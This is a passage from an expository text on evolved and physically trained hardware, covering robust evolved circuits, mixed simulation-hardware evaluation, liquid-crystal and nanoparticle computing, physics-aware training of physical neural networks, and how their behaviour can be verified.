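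Gordon and Bentley report that "a level of robustness" evolved in four out of five cases, though it was not guaranteed to extend to every condition within the envelope. They add that a similar approach had not worked for Miller, who varied a circuit's test inputs instead of its operating conditions. A plausible explanation is that a circuit's physics is similar at 20 °C and 25 °C, while one row of a truth table can't be used to predict the next.

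Five chips are also a small sample of a production line. By the formula for failure-free trials, a circuit that works on five randomly chosen chips could still fail on up to 45% of all chips, at the usual 95% confidence. Even that weak limit holds only if the five chips are new, because a circuit may have adapted to the particular chips on which it evolved. To show that fewer than 1% of chips would fail, the circuit would have to work on about 300 new ones without a failure. A manufacturer could afford to test a mass-produced design this way once, and the result would apply to every copy.

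Thompson and Layzell (2000) returned to the same problem in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. The available evidence on how the robust circuits worked is second-hand. In *Untidy Evolution*, Miller and Hartmann report Thompson's finding that robust evolved circuits with a clock exploited glitches. Using glitches breaks the digital rules, even in a circuit with a clock. If the report is accurate, selection for robustness did not simply lead evolution back to conventional design.

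However, glitches are much better understood than the discriminator's timer. They come from differences in gate delay, which manufacturers measure and simulators can include. Evolving for robustness may therefore have removed the circuits' dependence on uncharacterized physics while still allowing behaviour outside the digital abstraction. That would be a good trade-off for engineers, who could study such circuits with existing tools. But a single sentence about glitches does not show how much smaller or faster the robust circuits were than conventional ones.

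### Requiring a circuit to work in simulation too

Stoica and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found that evolved designs normally failed outside the specific model and narrow conditions in which they had evolved. Some circuits that had evolved in simulation did not work on programmable hardware, and some that had evolved on hardware did not work in simulation.

Simulators also have errors that evolution can exploit. Gordon and Bentley report that John Koza's group evolved many analogue circuits in the simulator SPICE but could not build them, because simulators often allow currents far higher than real components can carry. The group also simulated its circuits only at 27 °C, so designs did not score higher for working at other temperatures.

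Researchers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory addressed this problem by combining simulation and hardware tests, a method they called "mixtrinsic" evolution. In one version, the program tests every candidate both ways and combines the scores. In another, it randomly assigns each candidate to simulation or hardware in every generation. If the two are equally likely, a circuit that works only on hardware has about 1 chance in 1,000 of avoiding the simulator for ten generations. The random version needs only one test per candidate in each generation instead of two. The researchers later extended the method to mixtures of software models, such as a coarse and a detailed model of the same transistor, or models of different manufacturing processes.

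Requiring a circuit to work in simulation as well gives up more than testing on several chips does, because the circuit cannot depend on any effect that the simulator leaves out. A circuit tested only on five real chips could still pass by using an unknown effect that all five share. In Thompson and Layzell's simulations, the tone discriminator never distinguished the two tones, so mixed evaluation with their simulator would have eliminated it. In return, the engineer gets a working model of the circuit, which makes its behaviour much easier to explain and to predict under new conditions.

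Stoica's group also suggested reversing the method by rewarding circuits that behave differently on hardware and in simulation. The search would then favour circuits that rely on physical effects missing from the simulator. These circuits would make poor products, but they could show engineers where their models are wrong.

### Three failures that the tests had missed

Simulation alone can produce a dependable circuit if the tests are thorough enough. Stoica and colleagues wanted to evolve a logic gate from individual transistors and have it manufactured. They found that the usual tests for conventional gates were not enough, because human designers avoid certain faults without being told to. Their earlier evolved gates had shown three such faults.

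One was an OR gate, whose output should be 1 if either input is 1. During evolution, the program had applied the four input combinations in the order 00, 10, 01, 11. The correct outputs are 0, 1, 1, 1, so the output had to rise once and never had to fall. The evolved gate did this well, but when the researchers later tested it with other sequences, its output took far too long to return to 0.

The cure was to test every input change that should alter the output. For an OR gate there are six of these, from 00 to each of the other three combinations and back again. A sequence of seven inputs covers them all:

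00, 10, 00, 01, 00, 11, 00

This makes each simulation longer, but it closes the gap completely for a two-input gate, because the output should respond to no other changes.

Another fault appeared when the researchers connected an evolved AND gate to a copy of itself. The logic gate had evolved with a small fixed capacitor on its output and worked correctly with it, but its output voltage deteriorated when a second logic gate replaced the capacitor. The cause was the wiring of the inputs. A MOS transistor has an insulated terminal, called the gate, that controls the current between two others, the source and the drain. The evolved circuit's inputs were connected to sources and drains, so whatever drove it also had to supply some of its working current, which a copy of the circuit could not do well.

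One way to prevent this is to test each candidate with a copy of itself as the load, which checks both that the circuit can drive others and that others can drive it. The researchers also found a faster way, which was to let the inputs connect only to the insulated terminals. In their experiments, gates that could drive each other then evolved almost ten times faster.

The restriction is a design rule of the kind that unconstrained evolution was supposed to do without. It rules out some circuits that might have worked, but it guarantees a property that every logic gate needs, so the search doesn't have to discover it. Design knowledge helped in this case, although Thompson had warned that it can steer a search in unhelpful directions. The likely reason is that the rule concerned how the circuit connects to its neighbours and left its internal structure open.

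The last fault was harder to notice. A NAND gate gave the right answers when its inputs changed every few microseconds, but wrong ones when they changed over seconds. The circuit relied on electric charge that leaked away if the inputs stayed the same for too long. Any designer assumes that a logic gate should hold its output until its inputs change, but nobody had included this in the score. Testing only with slow inputs would have led evolution to produce slow gates. The researchers therefore simulated each candidate for a long period in short time steps, so the same test covered both speeds.

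All three faults arose because the circuits exploited whatever the tests left out, as Layzell's radios had exploited a measurement that lasted only 2 milliseconds. Uncharacterized physics did not cause the faults, since they arose in simulation, where the program had specified every physical effect.

### An evolved gate in silicon

Using these lessons, Stoica and colleagues evolved a gate that computes different functions depending on whether its supply voltage is 1.8 or 3.3 volts. At one voltage it is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. At the other it is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0. Gates that can change their function are useful in programmable chips, and as spare parts that let engineers correct a design error late in development.

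Each gene described one transistor's type, size and connections. Circuits started with three or four transistors and could grow to 30. Most of the group's experiments used 40 candidates for 400 generations, or about 16,000 evaluations. The program applied all the input changes that should alter the output, connected the inputs only to insulated terminals, and simulated 1.5 seconds of operation.

The resulting gate has six transistors. Ordinary NAND and NOR gates have four each, and a designer who wanted both functions would also need a multiplexer to choose between them. The comparison is not quite fair, because a multiplexer responds to a control signal rather than to the supply voltage. Stoica and colleagues knew of no conventional circuit that did the same thing as theirs.

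They had the gate manufactured in a 0.5-micrometre process and tested the finished chip with all the input sequences. The results agreed very well with the simulation. They described this as the first time anyone had made and tested a custom chip containing a circuit whose structure came from evolution.

The search used only the normal supply voltages and temperature. Afterwards, the researchers checked that the gate could drive a copy of itself, that it worked in the manufacturer's more detailed transistor model, and that it would work in another company's process. It also passed tests with the supply voltage 10% too high or too low, and at −20 and 200 °C. The researchers do not say whether these last tests used the real chip or a simulation, so the measurements on silicon confirm the gate's logic but not necessarily its tolerance of voltage and temperature changes.

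Checking tolerance after the search takes less computation than checking it during the search. Testing 16,000 candidates at four combinations of extreme voltage and temperature, as well as under normal conditions, would take five times as much simulation time. Stoica and colleagues found that most of their evolved gates passed the extreme tests without having evolved for them, so it was enough to discard the few that failed.

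That would not have worked for the tone discriminator, which tolerated a range of only about 10 degrees. But a logic gate only has to reach the right voltage soon enough, while the discriminator had to measure a length of time. The simulator also had no unknown effects for the gate to depend on. The gate's wide temperature range therefore reflects the task and the simulator as well as the better tests.

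Using the supply voltage to select the gate's function creates its own risk. The gate was tested at about 1.6 to 2.0 volts for one function and 3.0 to 3.6 volts for the other. If the supply dropped from 3.3 volts to 1.8, a conventional gate would slow down or stop working, but this gate would start to compute a different function while still producing valid logic levels. An engineer who knew about this could guard against it by monitoring the supply.

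The gate shows that evolution can find a compact circuit that is outside the standard library but can still be copied and predicted. Evolution did this by working within physics that the manufacturer had already described. But the gate is very small. Stoica and colleagues noted that most evolved designs in the literature had fewer than 20 components, and that simulation time grows steeply with circuit size. Testing every input change would also quickly take longer, since each added input doubles the number of input combinations.

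### Gates that are deliberately imprecise

The experimenters so far treated tolerance as something they had to add. Some advocates of unconstrained evolution made the stronger claim that relaxing the digital abstraction could itself make circuits more tolerant. Digital gates ignore small errors in voltage, but a digital system can fail completely if one gate gets stuck at 0 or 1. Miller and Hartmann asked whether evolution would do better with less exact components.

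They simulated multiplexers that take any real numbers as inputs and add a random error to their output:

y = a × (1 − c) + b × c + m × r

Here a and b are the two data inputs, c is the control input, and r is a random number between −1 and 1. The constant m, which Miller and Hartmann called the messiness, sets the size of the error. If m is 0 and all inputs are 0 or 1, the formula describes an ordinary digital multiplexer. They did not claim the formula was a realistic model of any electronic component.

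The task was to multiply two 2-bit numbers. There are 16 possible pairs, each with four output bits, so a perfect circuit gets 64 bits right. The program rounded the final outputs to 0 or 1 but did not round the signals between gates. It scored each circuit with 15 different sets of random errors, and a run ended only when some circuit was perfect with all 15.

Circuits that evolved with larger errors coped better when the researchers increased the errors further, but they were harder to find. A graph in Miller and Hartmann, *Evolving messy gates for fault tolerance*, shows the effort growing seemingly exponentially with m, from an average of 2,000 generations for digital gates to more than 30,000 for m = 0.25.

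The circuits also became smaller as m increased, because shorter paths accumulate less error. Under the formula, a messy gate lacks the amplification that a real logic gate uses to clean up a signal, so errors add up along a chain, as they did in the hypothetical picture-processing circuit. With m = 0.25, three gates in a row can shift a signal by as much as 0.75, which is enough to turn a 0 into a 1 after rounding.

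The researchers then fixed the outputs of randomly chosen gates at 1. They chose 1 because 50 of the 64 correct output bits are 0, so a circuit that outputs only zeros still gets most of them right. Among small circuits, they saw no clear difference between messy and digital gates. Among circuits with 30 gates, the messy ones lost fewer bits as the number of faults rose from one to six, even though no circuit had been exposed to such faults during evolution.

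This is the best evidence for the advocates' claim, but it has limits. To get large circuits, Miller and Hartmann had to reward size and accept circuits that were not perfect to begin with. They also did not compare the messy circuits with conventional ones. When they included the faults in the score, the circuits tolerated them even better but took more computation to find. Thompson had suggested the same approach in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, making tolerance part of the task instead of adding the usual spare components.

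A further experiment shows that imprecise gates do not produce tolerance by themselves. Miller and Hartmann gave each gate a random error at the start of a run and kept it fixed throughout, much as the transistors on a real chip keep their individual properties. The circuits evolved to use these errors, and a few percent of them needed only six gates, although seven appears to be the minimum for the digital versions of these multiplexers. In one of the six-gate circuits, the errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.40. The researchers tested these circuits only with the errors they had evolved with, and nothing had discouraged the circuits from depending on them.

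Circuits evolved from the same components therefore tolerated errors that varied during scoring, but could exploit errors that stayed fixed. This suggests that the variation produced the tolerance to noise, as it would if circuits were evaluated across an operating envelope. The experiments can't fully separate the effect of variation from the effect of non-digital gates, because random error is the only thing that makes a gate non-digital in this model.

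Exploiting fixed errors reduced the circuit from seven gates to six, but the smaller circuit suited one particular set of components. Miller and Hartmann pointed out that in a simulation anyone can inspect every detail of the "physics", copy the design exactly and verify its function mathematically. A factory could copy the six-gate circuit exactly only if it could also reproduce the six errors.

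Later work also made tolerance an explicit aim. *Evolutionary Synthesis of Failure-Resilient Analog Circuits* (2022) describes circuits evolved to compute square roots and natural logarithms even if a component fails. The search used NSGA-II, an algorithm that handles several objectives at once and keeps a range of compromises between them. Engineers can therefore see how much accuracy they would lose for more tolerance before choosing a circuit.

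### The oscillator on modern FPGAs

Research on evolving FPGA configurations directly largely stopped when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 family, because manufacturers then kept the meaning of the configuration bits secret. In 2015 independent engineers published the format for the inexpensive Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter used the iCE40 to test whether evolved circuits still depend on individual chips (*Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, 2021).

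They first measured how much the chips differed by loading a simple, hand-designed ring oscillator onto four chips of the same model, in the same room at about 20 °C. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz, a difference of about 6%. A digital designer would allow for this by choosing a slightly longer clock period.

They then evolved an oscillator without a clock, in the manner of Thompson's simulated one, but on a real chip. The program could use 96 logic blocks and restricted their wiring, because each block has 864 configuration bits and the full space was too large to search. A microcontroller counted the output pulses for one second, and the score was

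fitness = 1 / |f − n|

where f is the target frequency and n is the number of pulses. The population had 50 circuits and evolved for 100 generations.

The best circuit did not transfer well to other chips. On two it produced no measurable output, and on a third it ran at about 30 kilohertz, a completely different frequency. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and the output then dropped to 0 volts. After they cooled it to 7 °C, the circuit produced nothing for several minutes, until it warmed up again. In both cases normal behaviour returned at the normal temperature.

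This is a much worse result than the tone discriminator's loss of 7% in a new region of its chip. The hand-designed ring worked on all four chips with only small differences in speed, so the chips themselves were not the problem. But the evolved oscillator was also unreliable on its own chip, where its frequency differed from the target by as much as 100 hertz in repeated measurements.

The score helps explain this, because a circuit that is 4 pulses off the target scores 0.25 and one that is 1 pulse off scores 1. Late in the run, the best fitness jumped from about a quarter of the maximum to the maximum within five generations, an improvement of only 3 pulses. If a circuit's count varies by up to 100 from one second to the next, such a jump is mostly luck, and a program that makes 5,000 measurements will eventually record a lucky count. Measuring each circuit several times and keeping the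 worst score would have favoured steadier oscillators. Whitley and colleagues suspected that the short test and the steep score might be responsible.

The experiment confirms that evolved circuits can depend on a particular chip and temperature even on hardware newer than that of the 1990s. It can't show how a stable evolved circuit would transfer, because Whitley and colleagues tested only one circuit on three other chips, and that circuit was unstable. It also doesn't test the remedy of evolving a circuit under a controlled range of conditions, as Thompson did with the apparatus he named the Evolvatron, because they evolved theirs on one chip at room temperature.

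This dependence on individual boards also slows the research. Loading a configuration took about 3.5 seconds, and the researchers could not save time by spreading the population over several boards, because a circuit's score on one board is a poor predictor of its score on another. The differences between boards are useful to an experimenter who wants a robust circuit, because they supply the variation needed to evolve one.

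### Adjusting each chip after manufacture

Whitley and colleagues noted that most evolutionary circuit design now takes place in simulation, because manufacturers need designs that work on any device. They argued that this wastes each chip's individual properties. A search could instead adapt each chip separately.

This already works when the search has little freedom. Whitley and colleagues cite Takahashi and colleagues, who used a genetic algorithm to correct the timing of clock signals on finished chips. Gordon and Bentley describe a similar method for mobile phone filters, whose components differ slightly from their specifications after manufacture. Evolution adjusted each filter until it behaved as intended, so the manufacturer could use cheaper parts and discard fewer chips. In both cases engineers had designed the circuit, and the search used each chip's individual physics only to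 cancel its effects. Because the engineers knew what the circuit should do, they could test every adjusted chip against the same specification.

Space engineers have tried giving the search more freedom by evolving a new circuit when the temperature changes, so that no single circuit has to tolerate the whole range. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes an AND gate that had evolved at 27 °C and gave false responses as the temperature rose towards 180 °C. The researchers then evolved a new gate at 180 °C. *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) reports that circuits regained their function in this way at temperatures up to 280 °C.

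Keymeulen, Zebulum and Stoica found that, for the same degree of fault tolerance, a search that ignored faults produced better circuits in less computing time than one that accounted for them. Layzell's work may explain why. According to Gordon and Bentley, he found that when a fault disabled the best circuit in a population, another member often still worked because it retained parts of an older, different design. The tone discriminator's population had behaved similarly when Thompson moved it to a new region of the chip. This kind of tolerance depends on the whole population, so the device has to store many configurations and be able to test them.

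The method also needs a processor that can run the search without deteriorating much in the heat or cold that makes the circuit fail. *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers* identifies this as the remaining problem. Gordon and Bentley report that Stoica's group considered the method unsuitable for critical spacecraft controls, because nobody could validate the controls in flight, and concentrated instead on sensors and the processing of their data.

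## Computing with poorly understood materials and devices

Manufacturers had designed all the chips in these experiments for conventional electronics. In 2002 Julian Miller and Keith Downing argued in *Evolution in Materio* that this made the chips a poor medium for evolution. Engineers have perfected electronic components for top-down design, and Miller and Downing wrote that researchers who evolved circuits had been "abusing" these parts. If evolution could still exploit a chip's accidental physics, they reasoned, it might do much better in a material with "a rich and complicated physics". The paper gave its name to a line of research that Miller continued with several colleagues.

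In a position paper, also called *Evolution in Materio*, Simon Harding, Miller and Edward Rietman argued that an evolutionary search can exploit even a material that nobody understands. Miller later explained that he expected an advantage because a material with many physical effects, including unknown ones, gives the search more dimensions to adjust.

Dropping the design rules on a chip leaves every conventional circuit available, but switching to a new material does not. The best configuration of a liquid crystal may therefore be better or worse than the best circuit on a chip, and finding out requires experiments. The extra physical effects that the search can use in the material are also a drawback, because heat or the material's own history may change its behaviour through them.

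### A liquid-crystal display as a computer

Harding and Miller tried the idea on the liquid crystal in an ordinary display. The crystal's rod-shaped molecules have no fixed positions but tend to point the same way, and a voltage can turn them. The researchers took the display's glass off its driver circuit and laid it on a new version of the evolvable motherboard. *Evolution in Materio*, by Harding, Miller and Rietman, gives the fullest account.

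The board connected to the display at 64 points, each of which could join one of eight outside lines or none. One line carried the input signal, one led to the recorder, one was grounded, and the other five carried constant voltages between −10 and 10 volts. The evolving string therefore held 64 numbers from 0 to 8 and five 16-bit voltages, which allowed up to about 10⁸⁵ combinations. The display had more than 200 contacts and was only roughly aligned with the board, so many of the board's points touched several contacts at once.

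The experimenters did not know the display's internal structure or electrical characteristics. To avoid burning out its thin wires, they put a 4.7-kilohm resistor in every connection and had the program avoid dangerous settings, so even this search was partly constrained.

The task was again to distinguish two tones, now at 100 hertz and 5 kilohertz. The output had to stay below 0.1 volts for the low tone and above 0.1 volts for the high one. The score was

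fitness = number of samples in the correct state / total number of samples

so a constant output scored about one half. A population of 40 evolved for up to 100 generations at about a minute each. A full run took less than two hours, while Thompson's had taken two to three weeks.

Some runs failed. In a successful one, the output was unstable, but it was high most of the time for the fast tone and low most of the time for the slow one. Harding and colleagues said that a tone discriminator was easier to evolve in liquid crystal than in an FPGA. The comparison with Thompson's FPGA experiment is loose, because their tones were 50 times apart in frequency instead of 10, and the output only had to cross 0.1 volts instead of reaching 0 and 5. The scoring does favour liquid crystal, because Thompson's early runs failed when he scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and Harding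 and Miller succeeded with a score of that kind.

They assumed that the display acted as a network of resistors and capacitors. If so, the gain was modest, because one resistor and one capacitor already separate these tones. Connected as a high-pass filter, they pass a sine wave of frequency f with

gain = (f / f₀) / √(1 + (f / f₀)²), where f₀ = 1 / (2πRC)

With f₀ at 707 hertz, the filter passes 99% of a 5-kilohertz wave but only 14% of a 100-hertz one. Thompson had deliberately left such components out of his circuit, and the display may have supplied them.

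It is not certain that the liquid crystal was responsible for the result. The experimenters thought the board's switches were an unlikely cause because their capacitance is only about 20 picofarads. With a 4.7-kilohm resistor, that gives an f₀ of 1.7 megahertz, far too high. But if the signal also had to pass through 10 megohms of poorly conducting material, the same capacitance would lower f₀ to 800 hertz, between the two tones. Harding and colleagues acknowledged that they still had to prove the liquid crystal was responsible. Repeating the search with ordinary resistors in place of the display would have been a useful control.

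### A stored configuration that stopped working

When the experimenters reloaded a successful configuration into the same display, it failed. The behaviour returned if they let the population containing it evolve for another two or three generations, which takes two or three minutes. Thompson's circuit had lost about 7% of its score when moved to a new region of its chip, whereas this configuration stopped working in the same material in which it had evolved.

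Harding and colleagues blamed a lack of stability but could not say whether it lay in the liquid crystal or in another component. A likely explanation is that the stored voltages were only part of the solution. *Evolutionary computation based on nanocomposite training* (2020), a thesis on mixtures of liquid crystal and carbon nanotubes, describes a search space that includes both the voltages and the states the material can reach in response to them. In symbols,

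output = F(input, v, s)

where v stands for the voltages and s for the material's internal state, which depends on the voltages it has received so far. An experimenter can store v but not s. Layzell's oscillators may have had the same weakness, since some of them restarted only when he set their switches in the original order.

On this account, the extra generations helped because testing dozens of similar candidates pushed the material back towards its earlier state. Alternatively, the search may have found new voltages that suited the new state. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by replaying the last few recorded generations without selection. If the first is right, the old configuration should then work again.

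Harding and colleagues saw an advantage in evolving solutions directly in matter, because any solution the search finds must be physically realizable. The failed reload shows that this advantage is limited, since a high score guarantees only that the material behaved correctly once.

In 2005 Harding and Miller reported a harder task in *Evolution in Materio*, in which physical liquid crystal steered a simulated robot in real time to a destination behind obstacles. The group also evolved logic gates, but these were slow and sometimes stopped working, and the researchers concluded that liquid crystal was not suited to this use. Intermittent faults matter less in a robot controller than in a logic gate, because a robot can correct a wrong turn after its next sensor reading, while a computer uses a wrong bit in its next calculation.

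Some solid materials have done better. *Evolving Robot Controllers Using Carbon Nanotubes* (2015) describes controllers, made from nanotubes mixed into an insulating polymer, that guided both simulated and real robots. The controllers still worked when the experimenters introduced faults, errors and changes to the environment.

In the same year, Bose and colleagues evolved logic gates in a disordered network of gold nanoparticles about 200 nanometres across. By searching for suitable electrode voltages, they could make one network compute any of the 16 possible functions of two inputs. The gates still worked when they disturbed the voltages, and a network that warmed beyond its operating range recovered its function after cooling. Stored voltages can therefore remain valid in a disordered material. But the network works only at low temperatures, and its particles are arranged randomly, so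 a second network would probably need its own voltages.

### Training only the readout

The gold network returned to its old behaviour after a disturbance, which the liquid crystal apparently did not. Reservoir computing requires something similar of its material. The experimenter feeds signals into a material, called the reservoir, measures its response at many points, and trains only a weighted sum of the measurements:

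output = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the measurements and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The material must respond to its input in many different ways, and the effect of each input must fade, so that the material's state depends only on recent inputs.

According to *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024), researchers have built reservoirs from electronic, optical, magnetic and mechanical systems, and a computer can find the weights in one step by inverting a matrix. If the material changes, an engineer can measure it again and recalculate the weights. But training cannot alter what the material does. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021) called such training "inherently shallow" and proposed training the physical process itself.

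### Physics-aware training

A deep neural network is a program that passes data through many layers of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers have long built special hardware for such networks. Most of it imitates the program's mathematics operation by operation, for example with a grid of electronic components that multiplies a matrix. As with digital logic, its designers must suppress any physics that departs from the mathematics, including noise and differences between devices. Wright and colleagues instead let each device perform the transformation its physics naturally produces, and trained that transformation.

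Programmers train ordinary deep networks by backpropagation. It works backwards from the error at the output to calculate the gradient, which is the set of numbers describing how much a small change in each parameter would alter that error. Without backpropagation, an experimenter could estimate the gradient by changing one parameter at a time, but a device with 260 parameters would need about 260 extra measurements for every estimate. Evolutionary searches don't use gradients, but they too become slow when there are many parameters.

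Backpropagation needs a formula that a program can differentiate, and a metal plate does not come with one. In the published version of their paper, *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* (2022), Wright and colleagues wrote that earlier approaches had been unable to apply backpropagation directly to unconventional hardware. They solved the problem with a digital model of the device. Their method, physics-aware training, repeats five steps:

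1. Send an input x and the current parameters θ into the physical device.
2. Measure the device's output, y = f_device(x, θ).
3. Compare y with the correct answer and calculate the error L.
4. Use the digital model to estimate the gradient, g = (∂L/∂y) × (∂f_model/∂θ).
5. Change the parameters slightly to reduce the error: θ → θ − μg, where μ sets the size of the step.

Training in simulation alone uses the model in step 2 as well, and the engineer transfers the parameters to the device after training.

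Suppose a device with one parameter θ outputs y = 2θ + 0.5, its model predicts y = 1.5θ, and the correct output is 3. Training in simulation settles on θ = 2, where the model gives 3 but the device gives 4.5. Physics-aware training measures the error on the device, so θ keeps changing until the device itself gives 3, at θ = 1.25. The model has the wrong slope and no offset, but physics-aware training uses it only to decide whether to raise or lower θ.

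With many parameters, the estimated gradient g has to point in roughly the same direction as the true gradient G. For a small step,

new error ≈ L − μ(G · g)

which is lower than L whenever the angle between G and g is less than 90 degrees. Momeni and colleagues note that this is a much weaker requirement than a perfect model.

### Three devices and two tasks

In the main experiment, Wright and colleagues sent laser pulses through a crystal that converts near-infrared light into ultraviolet. Some frequencies in each pulse carried the data and others carried the parameters. A computer measured the spectrum of the ultraviolet light, rescaled it and encoded it in the next pulse. Five passes through the crystal made a network with about 250 physical parameters and 10 digital ones. Its input was 12 numbers describing a spoken vowel. The strongest of seven bands in the final spectrum indicated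 which vowel it was.

The other experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. A loudspeaker-like driver shook a metal plate in a pattern that encoded each image, and a microphone recorded the vibration. An electronic version used a simple transistor circuit.

| Device | Task | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pulses in a crystal | 7 vowels | 93% | At most about 40% after training in simulation alone |
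| Vibrating metal plate | 10 digits | 87% | About 10% with the plate's effect removed |
| Transistor circuit | 10 digits | 93% | 10% by guessing |
| Laser pulses combined with digital layers | 10 digits | 97% | About 90% for the digital layers alone |

Wright and colleagues tested their plate with the kind of control that the liquid-crystal experiments lacked. A computer rescaled the signals between passes, so it might have been doing much of the computation. When they replaced the plate with a step that left the signal unchanged and retrained the system, it did no better than guessing, which indicates that the plate had been doing most of the computation.

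The digit accuracies are not impressive by themselves, since ordinary software has exceeded 99% on MNIST for many years. Researchers hope instead for gains in speed and energy efficiency. Wright and colleagues pointed out that a process lasting nanoseconds can take seconds to simulate, but admitted that this comparison overstates the advantage. A digital computer can read a digit without simulating a vibrating plate. The 97% result is more relevant, because they estimated that a purely digital system would typically need at least ten times as many operations for a similar improvement. Even so, Momeni and colleagues described physical networks as "currently far from competitive" with digital ones.

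### Why training in simulation failed

Wright and colleagues had an accurate model of the crystal, including its noise, but training in simulation still failed. They attributed the failure to accumulating errors, since each simulated layer receives the slightly wrong output of the one before. If each layer adds an error of 1% and doubles whatever error it receives, five layers produce an error of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31%. Physics-aware training avoids this accumulation by starting each layer's calculation from the measured output of the previous layer.

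The optimizer probably makes the problem worse by exploiting the model's errors, as happened when John Koza's group evolved circuits in a simulator. Physics-aware training prevents this because the score always comes from the real device.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's mixed evaluation had also combined a model with hardware, but it required a circuit to work in both. A network trained by the physics-aware method only has to work in the device, so it can use physical effects that the model omits.

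However, this kind of training is unlikely to discover such an effect. If a parameter acts only through physics missing from the model, the model's derivative for that parameter is zero, and training never changes it. Blind mutation first made an ancestor of the tone discriminator sensitive to frequency, but a gradient calculated from the logic diagram could not have led to that mutation, because it changed nothing in the diagram. A model learned from measurements, unlike the diagram, can capture any effect that appears in the data, even one that nobody can name.

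### What a learned model can verify

A learned model partly restores verifiability in the sense of prediction. An engineer can train the model on some of the measurements and check how well it predicts the rest. This doesn't explain the crystal's behavior, since the numbers inside the model need not correspond to anything in the crystal. It also doesn't prove that the model will be accurate at temperatures or settings outside the data.

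The vowel experiment suggests that even the model's predictions hold only within a narrow range. The model described a single pass through the crystal very well, but it could not predict how the trained network of five passes would behave. If it could have, training in simulation would have worked. A model may therefore be accurate enough to guide training but too inaccurate to certify the result. The evidence for the 93% accuracy comes from testing the device on new examples, as with any black box.

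Training in simulation gives stronger evidence when it works, because good performance on the device is then a sign that the model and the device agree. Momeni and colleagues report that an approximate model with some random noise added is often sufficient for hardware without strong nonlinear effects or defects. Other laboratories can also repeat the training without the original equipment.

After training, a computer could still compare the measured output of each layer with the model's prediction. A growing difference would indicate that the device had changed. This check would not require knowing the correct answer to the task.

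Some newer methods need no digital model. Equilibrium propagation uses a device that naturally settles at a minimum of energy. The device settles once with only the input applied and again with its output pushed slightly towards the correct answer, and the difference between the two states gives the change for each parameter. Momeni and colleagues also describe physical local learning, which trains each layer separately and has worked with sound, microwaves and light. Engineers who use these methods don't have to build a model, but they also lose the predictions it would have given them. With equilibrium propagation, they still know that the update rule follows mathematically from one known property of the device, its tendency to minimize energy.

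### Drift, variation and retraining

Whichever method engineers use, the device must stay the same after training. Momeni and colleagues called this requirement arguably one of the most significant challenges for practical use, because mechanical drift and temperature changes harm both training and operation. Size is another obstacle. The largest example of physics-aware training they mention had 10,000 parameters, while the language models they discuss have billions. In the version of the review published in *Nature*, Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) still found no method that scaled to large models with the performance of ordinary backpropagation.

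Retraining can correct some drift. Suppose the offset in the earlier example drifts from 0.5 to 0.8. At θ = 1.25, the output becomes 3.3. A few more steps of physics-aware training, with the same inaccurate model, lower θ to 1.1, where the output is 3 again. The engineer needs no new model as long as the estimated gradient still points roughly the right way, but someone has to supply inputs with known answers wherever the device is in use.

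Variation between devices has to be handled the same way. Training on a new unit can start from the settings of the previous one, but each unit ends up with its own settings and needs its own test. For a device that is right about 93% of the time, measuring the accuracy to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence takes roughly 600 examples. A fast optical device can get through these quickly, but the test is slow on a device like the liquid-crystal display, where each evaluation took more than a second.

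Another approach is to choose settings that drift affects less. *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (2024) warns that a change of temperature or an installation error can invalidate trained parameters. Its method looks for settings where the error is low and also stays low nearby. Close to a minimum, a change ε in one parameter raises the error by about

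½hε²

where h is the curvature. Take a sharp minimum with an error of 0.01 and h = 200, and a flat one with an error of 0.02 and h = 2. Ordinary training prefers the sharp one. After a drift of 0.05, however, its error is 0.26, while that of the flat one is still only about 0.02.

The paper presents the link between sharp minima and fragile physical systems as new, but Thompson and colleagues used a similar idea in 1995, when they expected selection to favour strings that kept their score after a mutation. In both cases the protection covers only changes that resemble a change in the parameters. A flat minimum does not help if heat makes the device behave in a way that no nearby parameter setting could have produced.

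Ehrenstein (2025) reports on a training method by Sunada and colleagues that combines optimal control theory with direct feedback alignment. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error to every layer through fixed random connections, so training requires less knowledge of the device. In tests on an optoelectronic circuit, the method quickly reached accurate outputs and performed well despite environmental noise. But random noise is easier to handle than drift because its effects, unlike those of drift, tend to average out over many training steps.

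A material that trained itself could correct its own drift, but its test results would become less reliable over time as it kept changing itself. According to *Towards Engineering Material Neural Networks* (2026), networks with training fully embedded in the material do not yet exist, and researchers still adjust the springs of some mechanical networks by hand.

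## Unfamiliar designs that can still be checked

The trained crystal in Wright and colleagues' laser experiment was hard to verify because nobody could explain what its settings did, and because the model of the crystal could not predict how the trained network would behave. People debating strange machine-made designs often treat these as one problem, but either can occur without the other.

A design is unexplained if nobody can say why its parts produce its behaviour. A design depends on unmodelled physics if no available calculation predicts that behaviour. The tone discriminator had both problems. The simple ring oscillator that Whitley and colleagues loaded onto four chips had only the second, and only mildly. Engineers know why a ring oscillates, but nobody could have calculated each chip's exact frequency from the design.

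The reverse case, a baffling design whose model covers all the physics that matters, is more useful to an engineer. A program can calculate how such a design will behave under conditions that nobody has tested. In digital logic, it can sometimes prove what the design will do for every possible input.

### Radio chips made of pixels

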